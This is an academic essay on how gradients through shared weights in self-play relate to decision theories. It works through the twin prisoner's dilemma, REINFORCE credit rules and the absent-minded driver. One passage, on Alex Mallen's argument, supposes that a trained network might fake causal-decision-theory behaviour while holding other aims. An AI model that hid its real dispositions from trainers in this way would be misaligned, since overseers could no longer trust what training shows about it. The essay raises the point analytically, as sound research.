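# Training one network to play every side: policy-level counterfactuals in gradients through shared parameters

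## One network, several players: the question and the ideas it needs

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a game in which a player meets a copy of itself. The two players choose once each, at the same time and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from 2026 about training a language model, uses these payoffs (the player's own points come first):

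| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Player defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates gives up one point so that the other player gets two. If $a$ is 1 when the player cooperates and 0 when it defects, and $b$ is defined likewise for the copy, the player's reward is $2b - a$. For any fixed $b$, defecting earns one point more. But if the copy is certain to do whatever the player does, each gets 1 point if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects, so cooperating is better.

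Philosophers were arguing about this game in the 1970s, when a twin who reasons exactly as you do was hypothetical. The game is easy to set up with software, because anyone can copy an artificial agent's source code and successful software normally exists in many copies (Oesterheld, 2019).

The machine learning version also has a training process, which the philosophers' versions lack. In many training runs one neural network plays every seat in the game, so a change to the network changes all the players at once. Such training may reward whatever works best when every copy does it, and so produce networks that reason in line with two unorthodox theories of rational choice, functional and updateless decision theory. Whether it does depends on details of the training method that are easy to overlook, so we need to describe the method first.

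### How training changes the players

A policy is a rule that assigns, to each thing a player might observe, a probability for each action it could take. Here, a neural network computes the policy. It takes the observation as a list of numbers, combines them with a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), and outputs a probability for each action. This is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ under weights $\theta$. The program then samples, drawing one action at random according to those probabilities. For a language model, the observation is the prompt and the action is the whole written answer. In the twin game, every player reads the same rules and has two options, so the policy reduces to a single number, the probability $p$ of cooperating.

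Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the policy earns more reward, where reward is a score that the designers attach to what happened. The gradient supplies the direction of adjustment: it lists, for each weight, how fast the expected reward would rise if that weight went up slightly. Nobody can usually calculate this directly, because it would mean averaging over everything the policy might do, so practical methods estimate it from samples. The basic method is REINFORCE. After the network samples action $a$ and receives reward $R$, the weights change by

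$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make that same action more probable next time. A reward of 2 pushes twice as hard in that direction as a reward of 1, a reward of −1 pushes the other way, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights alone.

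The justification takes two lines. For one player choosing once, expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$. Its gradient is

$$\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

and the right-hand side is just the average REINFORCE step (leaving out $\alpha$) over the actions that the policy samples. Notice what the first expression leaves out. It differentiates the probability of each action but treats $R(a)$, the reward that the action brings, as a constant. That is correct for a lone player in a world that doesn't depend on its weights. In the twin game the reward also depends on what the copy does, and the copy's probabilities come out of the same $\theta$.

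Self-play is training in which a network's opponents or partners are the network itself or earlier versions of it. When several separate networks learn side by side, an action that worked for one of them yesterday may not work today because its opponents have changed. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this problem is worse in games without a common goal, because designers cannot use a shared reward to train all the networks centrally. Self-play makes the problem more manageable and guarantees opponents at about the learner's own level.

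In parameter sharing, one set of weights chooses the actions of several players. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe the usual form in team games, where each player gathers its own observations and rewards and the training program pools the resulting updates into one policy that every player uses. The network learns from every player's experience at once, and there is only one network to store. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which sharing was crucial for learning to coordinate well. Self-play counts as parameter sharing only when the network plays against its current version, because the weights of a stored older version stay frozen while the learner's weights change.

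Players that share weights can still behave differently, because players in different positions see different things. Even when two copies receive the same input, they have the same action *probabilities* but usually draw their actions separately. If $p$ is 0.9 in the twin game, both copies cooperate in 81% of games, both defect in 1%, and one cooperates while the other defects in the remaining 18%. A player earns +2 or −1 only in these mismatched games. In ordinary training, the learner therefore experiences lone defections. An engineer could prevent them by giving both copies the same random seed or by always taking the most probable action.

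### Four decision theories in the twin game

A decision theory is an account of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. The four theories that matter here differ over what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. An outcome's probability may depend on the option chosen, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory counts only causal dependence, not merely evidential dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) writes the quantity to maximise as $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d), obs]$, the expected utility if an outside intervention set the decision to $d$, given what the agent has observed. In the twin game, such an intervention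 would not affect the copy's decision. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each player gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting brings an extra 1,000 dollars whatever the twin does. The twin defects too, so each gets 1,000 dollars.

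Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. The formula is the same except that the agent conditions on its decision as it would on any other news: $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d, obs]$. Cooperating is evidence that one's twin also cooperates, so the usual view is that evidential theorists cooperate.

That verdict is less secure for copies that draw separately. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* explains why in a footnote. An agent that already knows its own $p$ learns nothing about the copy from its own draw, so it should defect. An agent that is sure $p$ is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which, should cooperate, because the copy is certain to match it. Between these extremes, the right choice depends on the agent's prior over $p$. If an agent considers every value of $p$ equally likely,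 it should put the chance of the copy cooperating at 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. Its expected payoff is then $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ of a point from cooperating and $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ from defecting, so an evidential theorist with this prior defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if uncertainty about $p$ accounts for more than half of the variance in the action.

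Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent should ask which output of that procedure would lead to the best outcome. They illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. It makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum from the other, even though neither causes the other to display 7336. Likewise, an FDT agent in the twin game does not consider cases where its reasoning concludes "defect" here and "cooperate" in the next room. It compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

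FDT differs from EDT in that it counts a correlation only if it comes from something that computes or models the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an imaginary case in which a lesion both causes cancer and makes people enjoy smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so a simple evidential theorist abstains. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not run the agent's decision procedure and its presence does not depend on what the procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares add that randomness in the agent weakens the correlation that FDT counts without eliminating it. Copies that draw separately share the probability $p$ of cooperating, and the natural reading of FDT is that the agent chooses $p$ for both. Each player's expected reward is $2p - p = p$, so the best choice is $p = 1$, to cooperate always.

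MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement between CDT and FDT to an ambiguity in what it means to change one's own policy. If both players run identical source code, it could mean altering the compiled program on one's own machine, which leaves the other player unchanged, or altering how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the other player too.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm $S$ that receives an input $X$, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The agent considers what would follow if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$ rather than $Z$. Most immediately, every program that calls $S$ on $X$ would receive $Y$. The agent picks the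 output with the highest expected utility over all the programs it cares about. The twin game is a program that calls $S$ twice on the same input, so a UDT agent cooperates.

UDT is called updateless because Dai's algorithm never explicitly revises its probabilities in the light of $X$, a feature the twin game does not show. In his first example, a coin lands heads and somebody asks the agent for 100 dollars. Had the coin landed tails, a predictor would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars if it expected the agent to pay on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money, but a UDT agent pays, because it still gives each branch a weight of one half and paying is the better plan if the predictor is accurate enough. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* accordingly describes the ideal as the best mapping from observations to actions. A policy can also be described as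 a mapping from observations to actions, which largely explains why people connect UDT with reinforcement learning.

### The inference and its two steps

The argument is that training reinforces whatever is best when all the copies do it, because they share the same weights and each update changes what all of them do. A network trained this way for long enough would learn to choose as if for all its copies, which is how an agent should choose under FDT and UDT.

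Part of the argument's appeal is that its standard of success looks like the one FDT's defenders use. Yudkowsky and Soares rate decision theories by the utility their followers collect on average over repeated encounters with a problem, and reinforcement learning is supposed to raise average reward over many episodes (an episode is one complete play of the game). Philosophers dispute that standard. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in some problems the rational choice leaves people poorer than the irrational one. Training does not require settling that dispute, but it does require a definite quantity to increase, and the argument takes for granted which quantity that is.

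The first step concerns the update rule and is a matter of calculus. Everyone agrees that an update moves all the copies, but not on how the rule picks the direction of the move. It could follow the individual gradient, which measures how a player's expected reward changes if that player's own policy shifts while the copies' policies stay fixed. Or it could follow the full gradient, which measures how expected reward changes if the shared weights shift and every copy shifts with them. The difference between the two is the copy term, which comes from the change in the copies' behaviour. Only the full gradient corresponds to a policy-level counterfactual, a question about what would happen if everyone running this policy acted differently. Game theorists draw the same contrast between unilateral and joint deviations. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but Emmons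 and colleagues stress that players may still gain by changing together.

The policy-level question is at least clear for a network, because one can nudge the shared weights $\theta$ and work out the effect on every player who uses them. Dai had to assume a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and Schwarz challenges FDT's defenders to explain how to evaluate such suppositions. The full gradient is well defined for a network, but a given training method may not follow it. Readers of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* disagreed on this point. One held that PPO, a popular refinement of REINFORCE, trains networks towards EDT. Another replied that PPO and REINFORCE both favour the defection that a causal theorist would choose. Several expected a different result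 from evolution strategies, which try random changes to a whole network and move towards the ones that score well.

The second step, from the update rule to the trained network, takes more than calculus. Suppose that training drives $p$ to 1 in the twin game. The network might have worked out that its copies will conclude whatever it concludes. It might equally have acquired a habit of picking the cooperative-looking option, or a concern for the other player's score. A player who values the copy's points as much as its own will give up one point to give the copy two, and can still follow CDT fully. All of these networks earn the same reward in training, but they could behave quite differently in the next game. If the network learns to defect instead, the explanation is just as ambiguous.

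*Alex Mallen's Shortform* defends a conditional version of this step that points towards CDT. If a network comes to seek reward on the current episode, Mallen argues, it will probably generalise to CDT, because training would remove any willingness to give up reward now for the sake of other episodes. He grants that a network with other aims could fake CDT, or could pick up arbitrary propensities that happened to go along with reward during training. The argument therefore depends on the network's aims, which cannot be inferred from the reward alone. Language models are a further complication, because they have already been trained on a good deal of decision theory before any game begins. In a sample from the first step of its training on twin games, Kimi K2.6, the model in the 2026 note, reasoned that it should cooperate because an identical copy would reach the same conclusion.

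## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy: two gradients from the same weights

Suppose that the player in the twin game cooperates with probability $p$ and the copy with probability $q$. Shared weights keep the two equal throughout training, but with separate letters we can ask what happens if one of them moves and the other stays put. The player's reward is $2b - a$, so its expected reward is

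$$V(p, q) = 2q - p.$$

The individual gradient is $\partial V/\partial p = -1$. If only the player becomes more cooperative, it loses a point for each unit of probability, so it should defect. The copy term is $\partial V/\partial q = +2$, because the player gains two points for each unit by which the copy becomes more cooperative. A change in the shared weights moves both probabilities at the same rate, and the chain rule adds the two effects:

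$$\frac{d}{dp}V(p,p) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial q} = -1 + 2 = +1.$$

The full gradient therefore points towards cooperation. It is also the slope of $V(p,p) = p$, which an FDT agent maximises when it chooses for both copies.

Because the game is symmetric, the +2 that a player receives when its copy cooperates is also what it gives its copy by cooperating. The full gradient of one player's reward therefore equals the individual gradient of the two players' total reward. The same change in $p$ would increase the objective of a network that chooses for all its copies and of one that gives its partner's reward the same weight as its own.

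Training changes a network's probabilities by adjusting its weights. The simplest model of this has a single weight $w$ and a logistic policy, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$, so $dp/dw = p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ this derivative is 0.09, so the individual gradient with respect to $w$ is −0.09 and the full gradient is +0.09. The weight starts at $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$. With a step size of 1, a step along the individual gradient lowers $w$ to 2.107 and $p$ to 0.892, while a step along the full gradient raises $w$ to 2.287 and $p$ to 0.908.

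If the copy had kept cooperating with probability 0.9, the step towards defection would have raised the player's expected score from 0.9 to $2 \times 0.9 - 0.892 = 0.908$ points. But the copy runs on the same weight, so its probability of cooperating also fell to 0.892, and each player's expected score fell from 0.9 to 0.892. Every later step along the individual gradient lowers both scores again, until the copies almost always defect and earn almost nothing.

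### Four ways of handing out credit

REINFORCE works from sampled games, and whoever implements it must choose which reward multiplies the gradient term for each action. Let $s(a) = \nabla_w \log \pi(a)$ be that term. Moving the weights along it makes action $a$ more probable. For the logistic policy, it is $1-p$ for cooperating and $-p$ for defecting, or +0.1 and −0.9 at $p = 0.9$. Its average over actions sampled from the policy is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

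**Own reward.** The program credits each action with the reward of the player who took it, so the player's contribution is $(2b - a)\,s(a)$. The copy draws its action separately, so $b$ is independent of $a$ and the term $2b\,s(a)$ averages to zero. The remaining term, $-a\,s(a)$, averages to $-p(1-p)$, which is the individual gradient. The copy's cooperation gives the player two points but adds only noise to the update. The copy's action contributes the same amount on average as the player's.

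With summed reward, the program credits each action with the total for both players, $(2b - a) + (2a - b) = a + b$. The average of $(a+b)\,s(a)$ is $+p(1-p)$, which is the full gradient.

**One reward on both actions.** The program uses one player's reward to reinforce both that player's action and the copy's. The contribution is $(2b-a)\,[s(a) + s(b)]$. The $s(a)$ term averages to $-p(1-p)$, as before, and the $s(b)$ term averages to $+2p(1-p)$. Their sum is $+p(1-p)$, again the full gradient.

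When the opponent is a frozen copy, the program treats it as a fixed part of the world and learns only from the player's action. The average update is $-p(1-p)$, the individual gradient. In this game it doesn't matter whether the frozen weights are current or a week old, because the individual gradient with respect to $p$ is $-1$ for every value of $q$.

The table gives the step in $w$ that each rule takes after each outcome at $p = 0.9$. The own-reward and summed-reward rules produce one contribution per player, so their entries are the average of the two players' contributions.

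| Rule | Both cooperate (81%) | Only the player cooperates (9%) | Only the player defects (9%) | Both defect (1%) | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | +0.10 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Summed reward | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.09 |
| One reward on both actions | +0.20 | +0.80 | −1.60 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Frozen copy | +0.10 | −0.10 | −1.80 | 0 | −0.09 |

Under the own-reward rule, the average update at $p = 0.9$ pushes the network towards defection, even though in about four games in five both players cooperate, receive 1 each and push it towards cooperation. Mismatched games are rarer but produce larger updates. In these games the defector receives 2 and the cooperator −1, and REINFORCE changes the weight more for a rewarded action when that action was unlikely, as defection is here.

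The own-reward calculation also applies beyond this game. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) studied what kind of equilibrium training reaches in simulated markets where one network sets prices for many merchants. They write $\hat V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected reward of a randomly chosen player who follows $\pi_1$ while everyone else follows $\pi_2$. They prove that the ordinary shared update, in which each player's experience enters with that player's own reward, is on average the gradient of $\hat V$ in its *first* argument only, evaluated where both arguments are the current policy. Pooling more players' experience makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its expected direction. The own-reward and frozen-copy rules agree in the table because, when the frozen copy is current, they estimate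 the same quantity from different amounts of data.

Vadori and colleagues also prove that such updates come to an end if there is a bounded score that rises whenever a player finds a profitable deviation from playing against itself. They think of this score as the skill being learnt. A sequence of updates that each gain at least $\epsilon$ must then stop after finitely many steps, at a policy from which no single player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. In the twin game, the probability of defecting is such a score. Against a copy that cooperates with probability $x$, switching from $x$ to $y$ gains $x - y$, which is positive only if the player defects more. The theorem therefore guarantees an endpoint where the cooperation probability $p$ is at most $\epsilon$. Real gradient steps shrink as $p$ approaches zero, so the theorem describes an idealised version of training, but real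 gradient steps also lower $p$.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this gradient "naive", as does *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Hutter objects that it implicitly treats the opponent's parameters as static when the opponent is learning too. That assumption is even less accurate with shared weights, because the opponent's parameters receive exactly the same update.

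### Why a baseline does not help

In practice, programs rarely multiply by the raw reward. They first subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward in that situation, so the update depends on whether an action did better or worse than usual. In the twin game, the baseline rises as the copies cooperate more, but subtracting it does not change the expected update because it does not depend on the action the player takes.

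It doesn't. If the baseline $c$ does not depend on the player's action, it changes the average update by

$$-c\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a) = -c\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = -c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Policy Optimization*, give the corresponding proof for two-player games of many moves, with the expected reward from the current state as the baseline. A baseline does change the individual steps. Under the own-reward rule at $p = 0.9$, subtracting the average reward of 0.9 from each reward changes the step after mutual cooperation from +0.10 to +0.01, the step after a mismatch from −0.95 to −0.59, and the step after mutual defection from 0 to +0.81. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the steps still average −0.09.

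The copy samples its action separately, so the own-reward rule allows a baseline that depends on that action. The program could subtract $2b$, the part of the player's reward that comes from the copy's action, without changing the average step. This shows that the rule gives the player no credit for its copy's cooperation.

The proof needs the baseline to be independent of the player's own action. Suppose a program subtracts the average of the two players' rewards *in the same game*. That average is $(a+b)/2$, which depends on $a$. The player's adjusted reward becomes $\tfrac{3}{2}(b - a)$, and the gradient with respect to $p$ goes from −1 to −1.5. The program now rewards the player for beating its copy, so it pushes harder towards defection.

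### Reward sharing under another name

The summed-reward rule and the rule that puts one reward on both actions have the same average step in the table. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds in every symmetric two-player game.

Aghajohari and colleagues wanted agents that reciprocate in repeated games, so they trained them against a "detective", a second network that approximates the best response to the agent. Agents trained only against the detective learned to exploit it, because it tolerated some defection, and they did not cooperate with themselves. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they opened by defecting. The researchers then added a phase of self-play in which the agent's reward reinforces both its own actions and those of its copy. With that phase, the agents learned to cooperate first and then mirror the other player. In the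 Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid and can take each other's coins, they scored 0.33 against themselves, compared with 0.34 for a pair that always cooperates.

If two copies of one policy play a symmetric game and each is equally likely to start in either position, they have the same expected reward, so each copy's expected reward is half the expected total for every setting of the weights. Its gradient is then also half the gradient of the total, so raising one player's reward through both copies is the same as raising the total through both copies. We can check this outcome by outcome in the twin game. The rule that applies one reward to both actions steps by +0.80 when only the player cooperates and by −1.60 when only the player defects. If the program picks at random which player's reward to use, these steps average to −0.40, the summed-reward entry.

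Symmetry is essential here. If one seat could earn much more than the other, using that seat's reward to train both seats' actions would teach the network to favor that seat, however much the other lost.

An engineer may describe the training as giving the players a common goal, which fits CDT, or as letting one self-interested player choose for both copies, which fits FDT. The average update is the same under both descriptions, up to a constant factor, which limits what anyone can infer about a network's decision theory from the fact that it learned to cooperate.

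A corollary in the same appendix covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When two copies play a symmetric zero-sum game, each copy's expected payoff is zero whatever the policy, so the full gradient is zero everywhere. For example, a network might play rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of this network, paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the individual gradient favours paper. The copy term cancels this gradient exactly, because the copy switches to paper too, and the player loses as much from that as it gains from its own switch.

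All ways of playing chess are equally good for a policy that plays both sides, so nobody could train a chess program by following the full gradient of one side's result. Yet self-play produced superhuman players of chess and Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that in symmetric zero-sum games one policy can serve both players, with each reading the board from its own side, and that designers can then use standard single-agent methods. Those methods work because they improve a player against an opponent whose play they take as given, so successful self-play depends on leaving out the copy term.

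According to the same overview, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but in general it can oscillate or cycle. In the twin game it converges because defection is better against every $q$, but the equilibrium it reaches is bad for both copies.

### Keeping or dropping the copy term by design

REINFORCE with own rewards drops the copy term by default, whereas automatic differentiation of the expected reward keeps it. If the rules of a game are smooth formulas, a program can compute expected reward directly from the weights and differentiate it automatically. In the twin game, the expected reward is $2p - p$. Both $p$'s depend on the same $w$, so the program returns the full gradient.

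*Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) is about finding approximate Nash equilibria of games with infinitely many players, such as markets with a continuum of firms. Martin and Sandholm had to prevent this problem because they represent all the strategies with one network, which takes a description of a player as input and returns that player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is defined by unilateral deviations, but when players share parameters, it is impossible to differentiate with respect to one player's parameters alone. They point out that in a two-player zero-sum game the shared parameters would not move at all, because the two players' gradients would cancel.

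Their solution, the shared-parameter simultaneous gradient, copies the current parameters $s$ into $r$. It picks a player at random, computes that player's strategy with $r$ and everyone else's with $s$, and differentiates the chosen player's utility with respect to $r$ alone. $r$ and $s$ have equal values but are treated as separate variables. Martin and Sandholm illustrate this with the function $xy^2$ at $x = y = 1$, whose derivative is 1 with respect to $x$ and 2 with respect to $y$. If both variables were one shared weight, the function would be $x^3$ and its derivative would be 3, the sum of the two partial derivatives.

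In their experiments, which include a model of firms choosing how much to produce, the amount that players could gain by deviating alone fell towards zero during training, as they intended. They needed a method for this because a program with a single copy of the shared parameters follows the full gradient. Adding one duplicate of the parameters makes it follow the individual gradient instead, with the same network, game and rewards.

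There is also a family of methods that looks as if it should restore the copy term and, in this game, does not. An opponent-aware learner assumes that its opponent will take a gradient step of its own and differentiates through that step. The best-known version is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Hutter writes player A's LOLA gradient as the derivative of

$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\; \theta_B + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)\big)$$

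with respect to $\theta_A$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step that A expects from B. In the twin game $V_B = 2p - q$. B's own gradient depends only on $q$, so nothing that A does can alter B's next step, and A's LOLA gradient is the same as its naive one. LOLA asks how the player's change would influence what the opponent learns. The copy term comes from the opponent making the identical change, which requires no influence.

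Hutter obtained cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas only after changing the game so that each player could predict how the other would act towards it and respond to the prediction. The players have separate parameters. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged payoffs of about 29, where mutual cooperation gives 30. Pairs of naive learners with the same ability to predict learned to defect. Even when Hutter started naive learners close to a policy of matching the opponent's predicted move, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps.

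### When the best shared policy is a mixture

So far the full gradient has favoured cooperation and the individual gradient defection. The contrast is a feature of the payoffs. Suppose that a lone defector earns +10 instead of +2 and everything else stays the same. Defection is still better whatever the copy does, since 10 beats 1 and 0 beats −1. Expected reward becomes

$$V(p,q) = pq - p(1-q) + 10(1-p)q = 10q - p - 8pq.$$

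The individual gradient is $-1 - 8q$, still negative everywhere, so the own-reward and frozen-copy rules still lead to universal defection and a reward of zero. (The age of a frozen copy now affects the size of the step, though not its sign.) The copy term is $10 - 8p$. With a shared $p$, expected reward is

$$V(p,p) = 9p - 8p^2,$$

with slope $9 - 16p$. It peaks at $p = 9/16$, where each player expects $81/32 \approx 2.53$ points. If both copies always cooperated, each would get only 1.

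Cooperating a little more than half the time is best because the copies sample their actions separately, and a mismatched game now yields nine points between the two players, while mutual cooperation yields two. The policy cannot choose which copy will defect, but randomising makes mismatches frequent, and each copy is the defector in half of them on average. "Whatever does best if every copy adopts it" therefore describes a policy, and the best policy need not be a single action that every copy takes. An FDT agent that sets $p$ for both copies would choose 9/16. Training that follows the full gradient would reach the same value, whether it uses summed rewards or, as in evolution strategies, tests random changes to the shared weights.

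Early in training, the two gradients would be hard to tell apart because both reduce cooperation. At $p = 0.9$, the individual gradient is −8.2 and the full gradient is −5.4. They have opposite signs only below $p = 9/16$, where the full gradient becomes positive. Training on the full gradient therefore settles at 9/16, while training on the individual gradient continues to zero. A fall in cooperation in this game does not, by itself, show that training ignored the copies.

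Let $R$ be the reward for mutual cooperation, $T$ the reward for a lone defector (the temptation), and $S$ the reward for a lone cooperator. At $p = 1$ the slope of the shared expected reward is $2R - (T + S)$, so certain cooperation is the best shared policy if $R$ is at least $(T+S)/2$, and a mixture is better if $R is lower. Hutter lists $R > (T+S)/2$ among the usual assumptions about the prisoner's dilemma, where it makes steady cooperation better than taking turns to defect. With $R = 1$ and $S = -1$, the threshold is $T = 3$. The original game has $T = 2$, so certain cooperation is its best shared policy.

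The mixture also arises because both copies receive the same input. Vadori and colleagues note that designers can include a player's index in what it observes, so that a single network can act differently in different seats. If the copies' inputs in the +10 game included "seat one" and "seat two", the network could always defect in one seat and always cooperate in the other, for an average reward of 4.5 per seat. Training on the summed reward could produce that arrangement, although the player in the cooperating seat would lose a point every time.

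### Copies that must act alike

If both copies draw with the same random seed, neither ever defects alone, so expected reward is $p$ whether a lone defector would have earned 2 or 10. The best policy is then to always cooperate. In the +10 game, this gives each copy an expected reward of 1 point, compared with a maximum of 2.53 when they draw separately.

It also changes what the own-reward rule does. The rule's average step is the sum, over actions, of $\nabla\pi(a)$ times the average reward in the games where the player took $a$. For two actions and the logistic policy, that comes to

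$$p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{cooperate}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{defect}]\big).$$

With a shared seed, players who cooperate always meet a cooperator and average 1, while players who defect always meet a defector and average 0. The step is $+p(1-p)$, the full gradient. The same update rule that led to defection now leads to cooperation, although the rewards and how the program assigns them have not changed.

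If the two draws have correlation $\rho$, the probability of meeting a cooperator is $\rho$ higher for a player who cooperates than for one who defects. In the original game, cooperating therefore earns $2\rho - 1$ more on average than defecting. The own-reward rule gives the individual gradient at $\rho = 0$ and the full gradient at $\rho = 1$, and the gradient changes sign at $\rho = 1/2$.

This partly reconciles the readers of the Kimi note who disagreed over whether policy-gradient methods favour evidential or causal decision theory. REINFORCE compares actions by the rewards that accompanied them, as an evidential theorist does. But it averages over games played at one setting of the weights, so when the copies draw their actions separately, its comparison is the one an evidential theorist would make if they already knew $p$. That theorist should defect, just as a causal theorist would.

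## The absent-minded driver and team games: when the two gradients agree

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver on a road with two junctions. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look identical, and at the second the driver has forgotten passing the first. The driver therefore can't plan to continue once and then exit, and can only choose in advance a single probability $p$ of continuing, to use at any junction. In the twin game, the two choices match because two players run the same policy. Here one driver applies the same policy twice, and Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the choices are correlated only because the agent's memory is imperfect.

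Before the trip, the expected value of a plan (its ex ante utility) is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best plan is to continue with probability $p = 2/3$, which is worth 4/3, because this driver can act differently at the two junctions only by randomising.

Suppose the driver has considered only the two deterministic plans and has chosen always to continue. On reaching a junction, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$, which beats the 1 point from continuing. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, though neither the driver's information nor preferences have changed. But a driver who would exit at any junction can only be at the first one, where it is better to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein call this reasoning circular.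 Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox.

### Adding up one-off deviations

We can use separate letters for the two junctions, as we did for the two players in the twin game. If the driver continues with probability $p_1$ at the first junction and $p_2$ at the second, the trip is worth $4p_1 - 3p_1p_2$ on average. Now suppose the driver deviates at one junction and follows the plan $p$ at the other.

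At the first junction, exiting yields 0 and continuing yields $4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p$. Each unit of extra probability on continuing there gains $4 - 3p$. At the second, continuing yields 1 and exiting yields 4, so each unit loses 3. The driver always reaches the first junction but reaches the second only with probability $p$. Weighting the two effects accordingly gives

$$1 \times (4 - 3p) + p \times (-3) = 4 - 6p,$$

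which is exactly the derivative of $U(p)$. Neither deviation takes any account of what the same change would do at the other junction, yet together they give the slope for changing both.

At $p = 1$ the slope is −2, so always continuing was not the best plan, and the driver who had planned it was right to want to exit more often. At $p = 2/3$ the slope is zero, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

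REINFORCE finds this plan too. With the logistic policy, the gradient term is $1-p$ for continuing and $-p$ for exiting, and the program multiplies the terms for all of a trip's decisions by the value of the trip. Exiting at once brings no reward and no update. Trips that end at the second junction occur with probability $p(1-p)$ and produce a step of $4(1-2p)$, while trips past both junctions occur with probability $p^2$ and produce a step of $2(1-p)$. The average is

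$$4p(1-p)(1-2p) + 2p^2(1-p) = p(1-p)(4-6p).$$

This is the same arithmetic as giving both actions one reward in the twin game. That was a special design choice, but here it is the ordinary way to train a single agent, since the same driver makes both decisions.

The program has to learn from both junctions. If it updated only on decisions at the first, the gradient would be $4 - 3p$, which is positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so the driver would learn always to continue. If it updated only on decisions at the second, the driver would learn always to exit. The full gradient sums the contributions from every place where the policy acts, each weighted by how often it acts there.

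### What a causal reasoner must believe

To use this calculation on the road, the driver needs a probability of being at each junction. A driver who follows plan $p$ passes through an average of $1 + p$ junctions per trip, of which one is the first and $p$ are the second. If the driver's beliefs follow these frequencies, the first junction has probability $1/(1+p)$ and the second has $p/(1+p)$. Continuing is then better than exiting by

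$$\frac{4 - 6p}{1 + p},$$

which has the same sign as the slope of $U$. A driver who holds these beliefs and reasons causally, taking the choice at the other junction as given, is satisfied with $p = 2/3$ and with no other plan.

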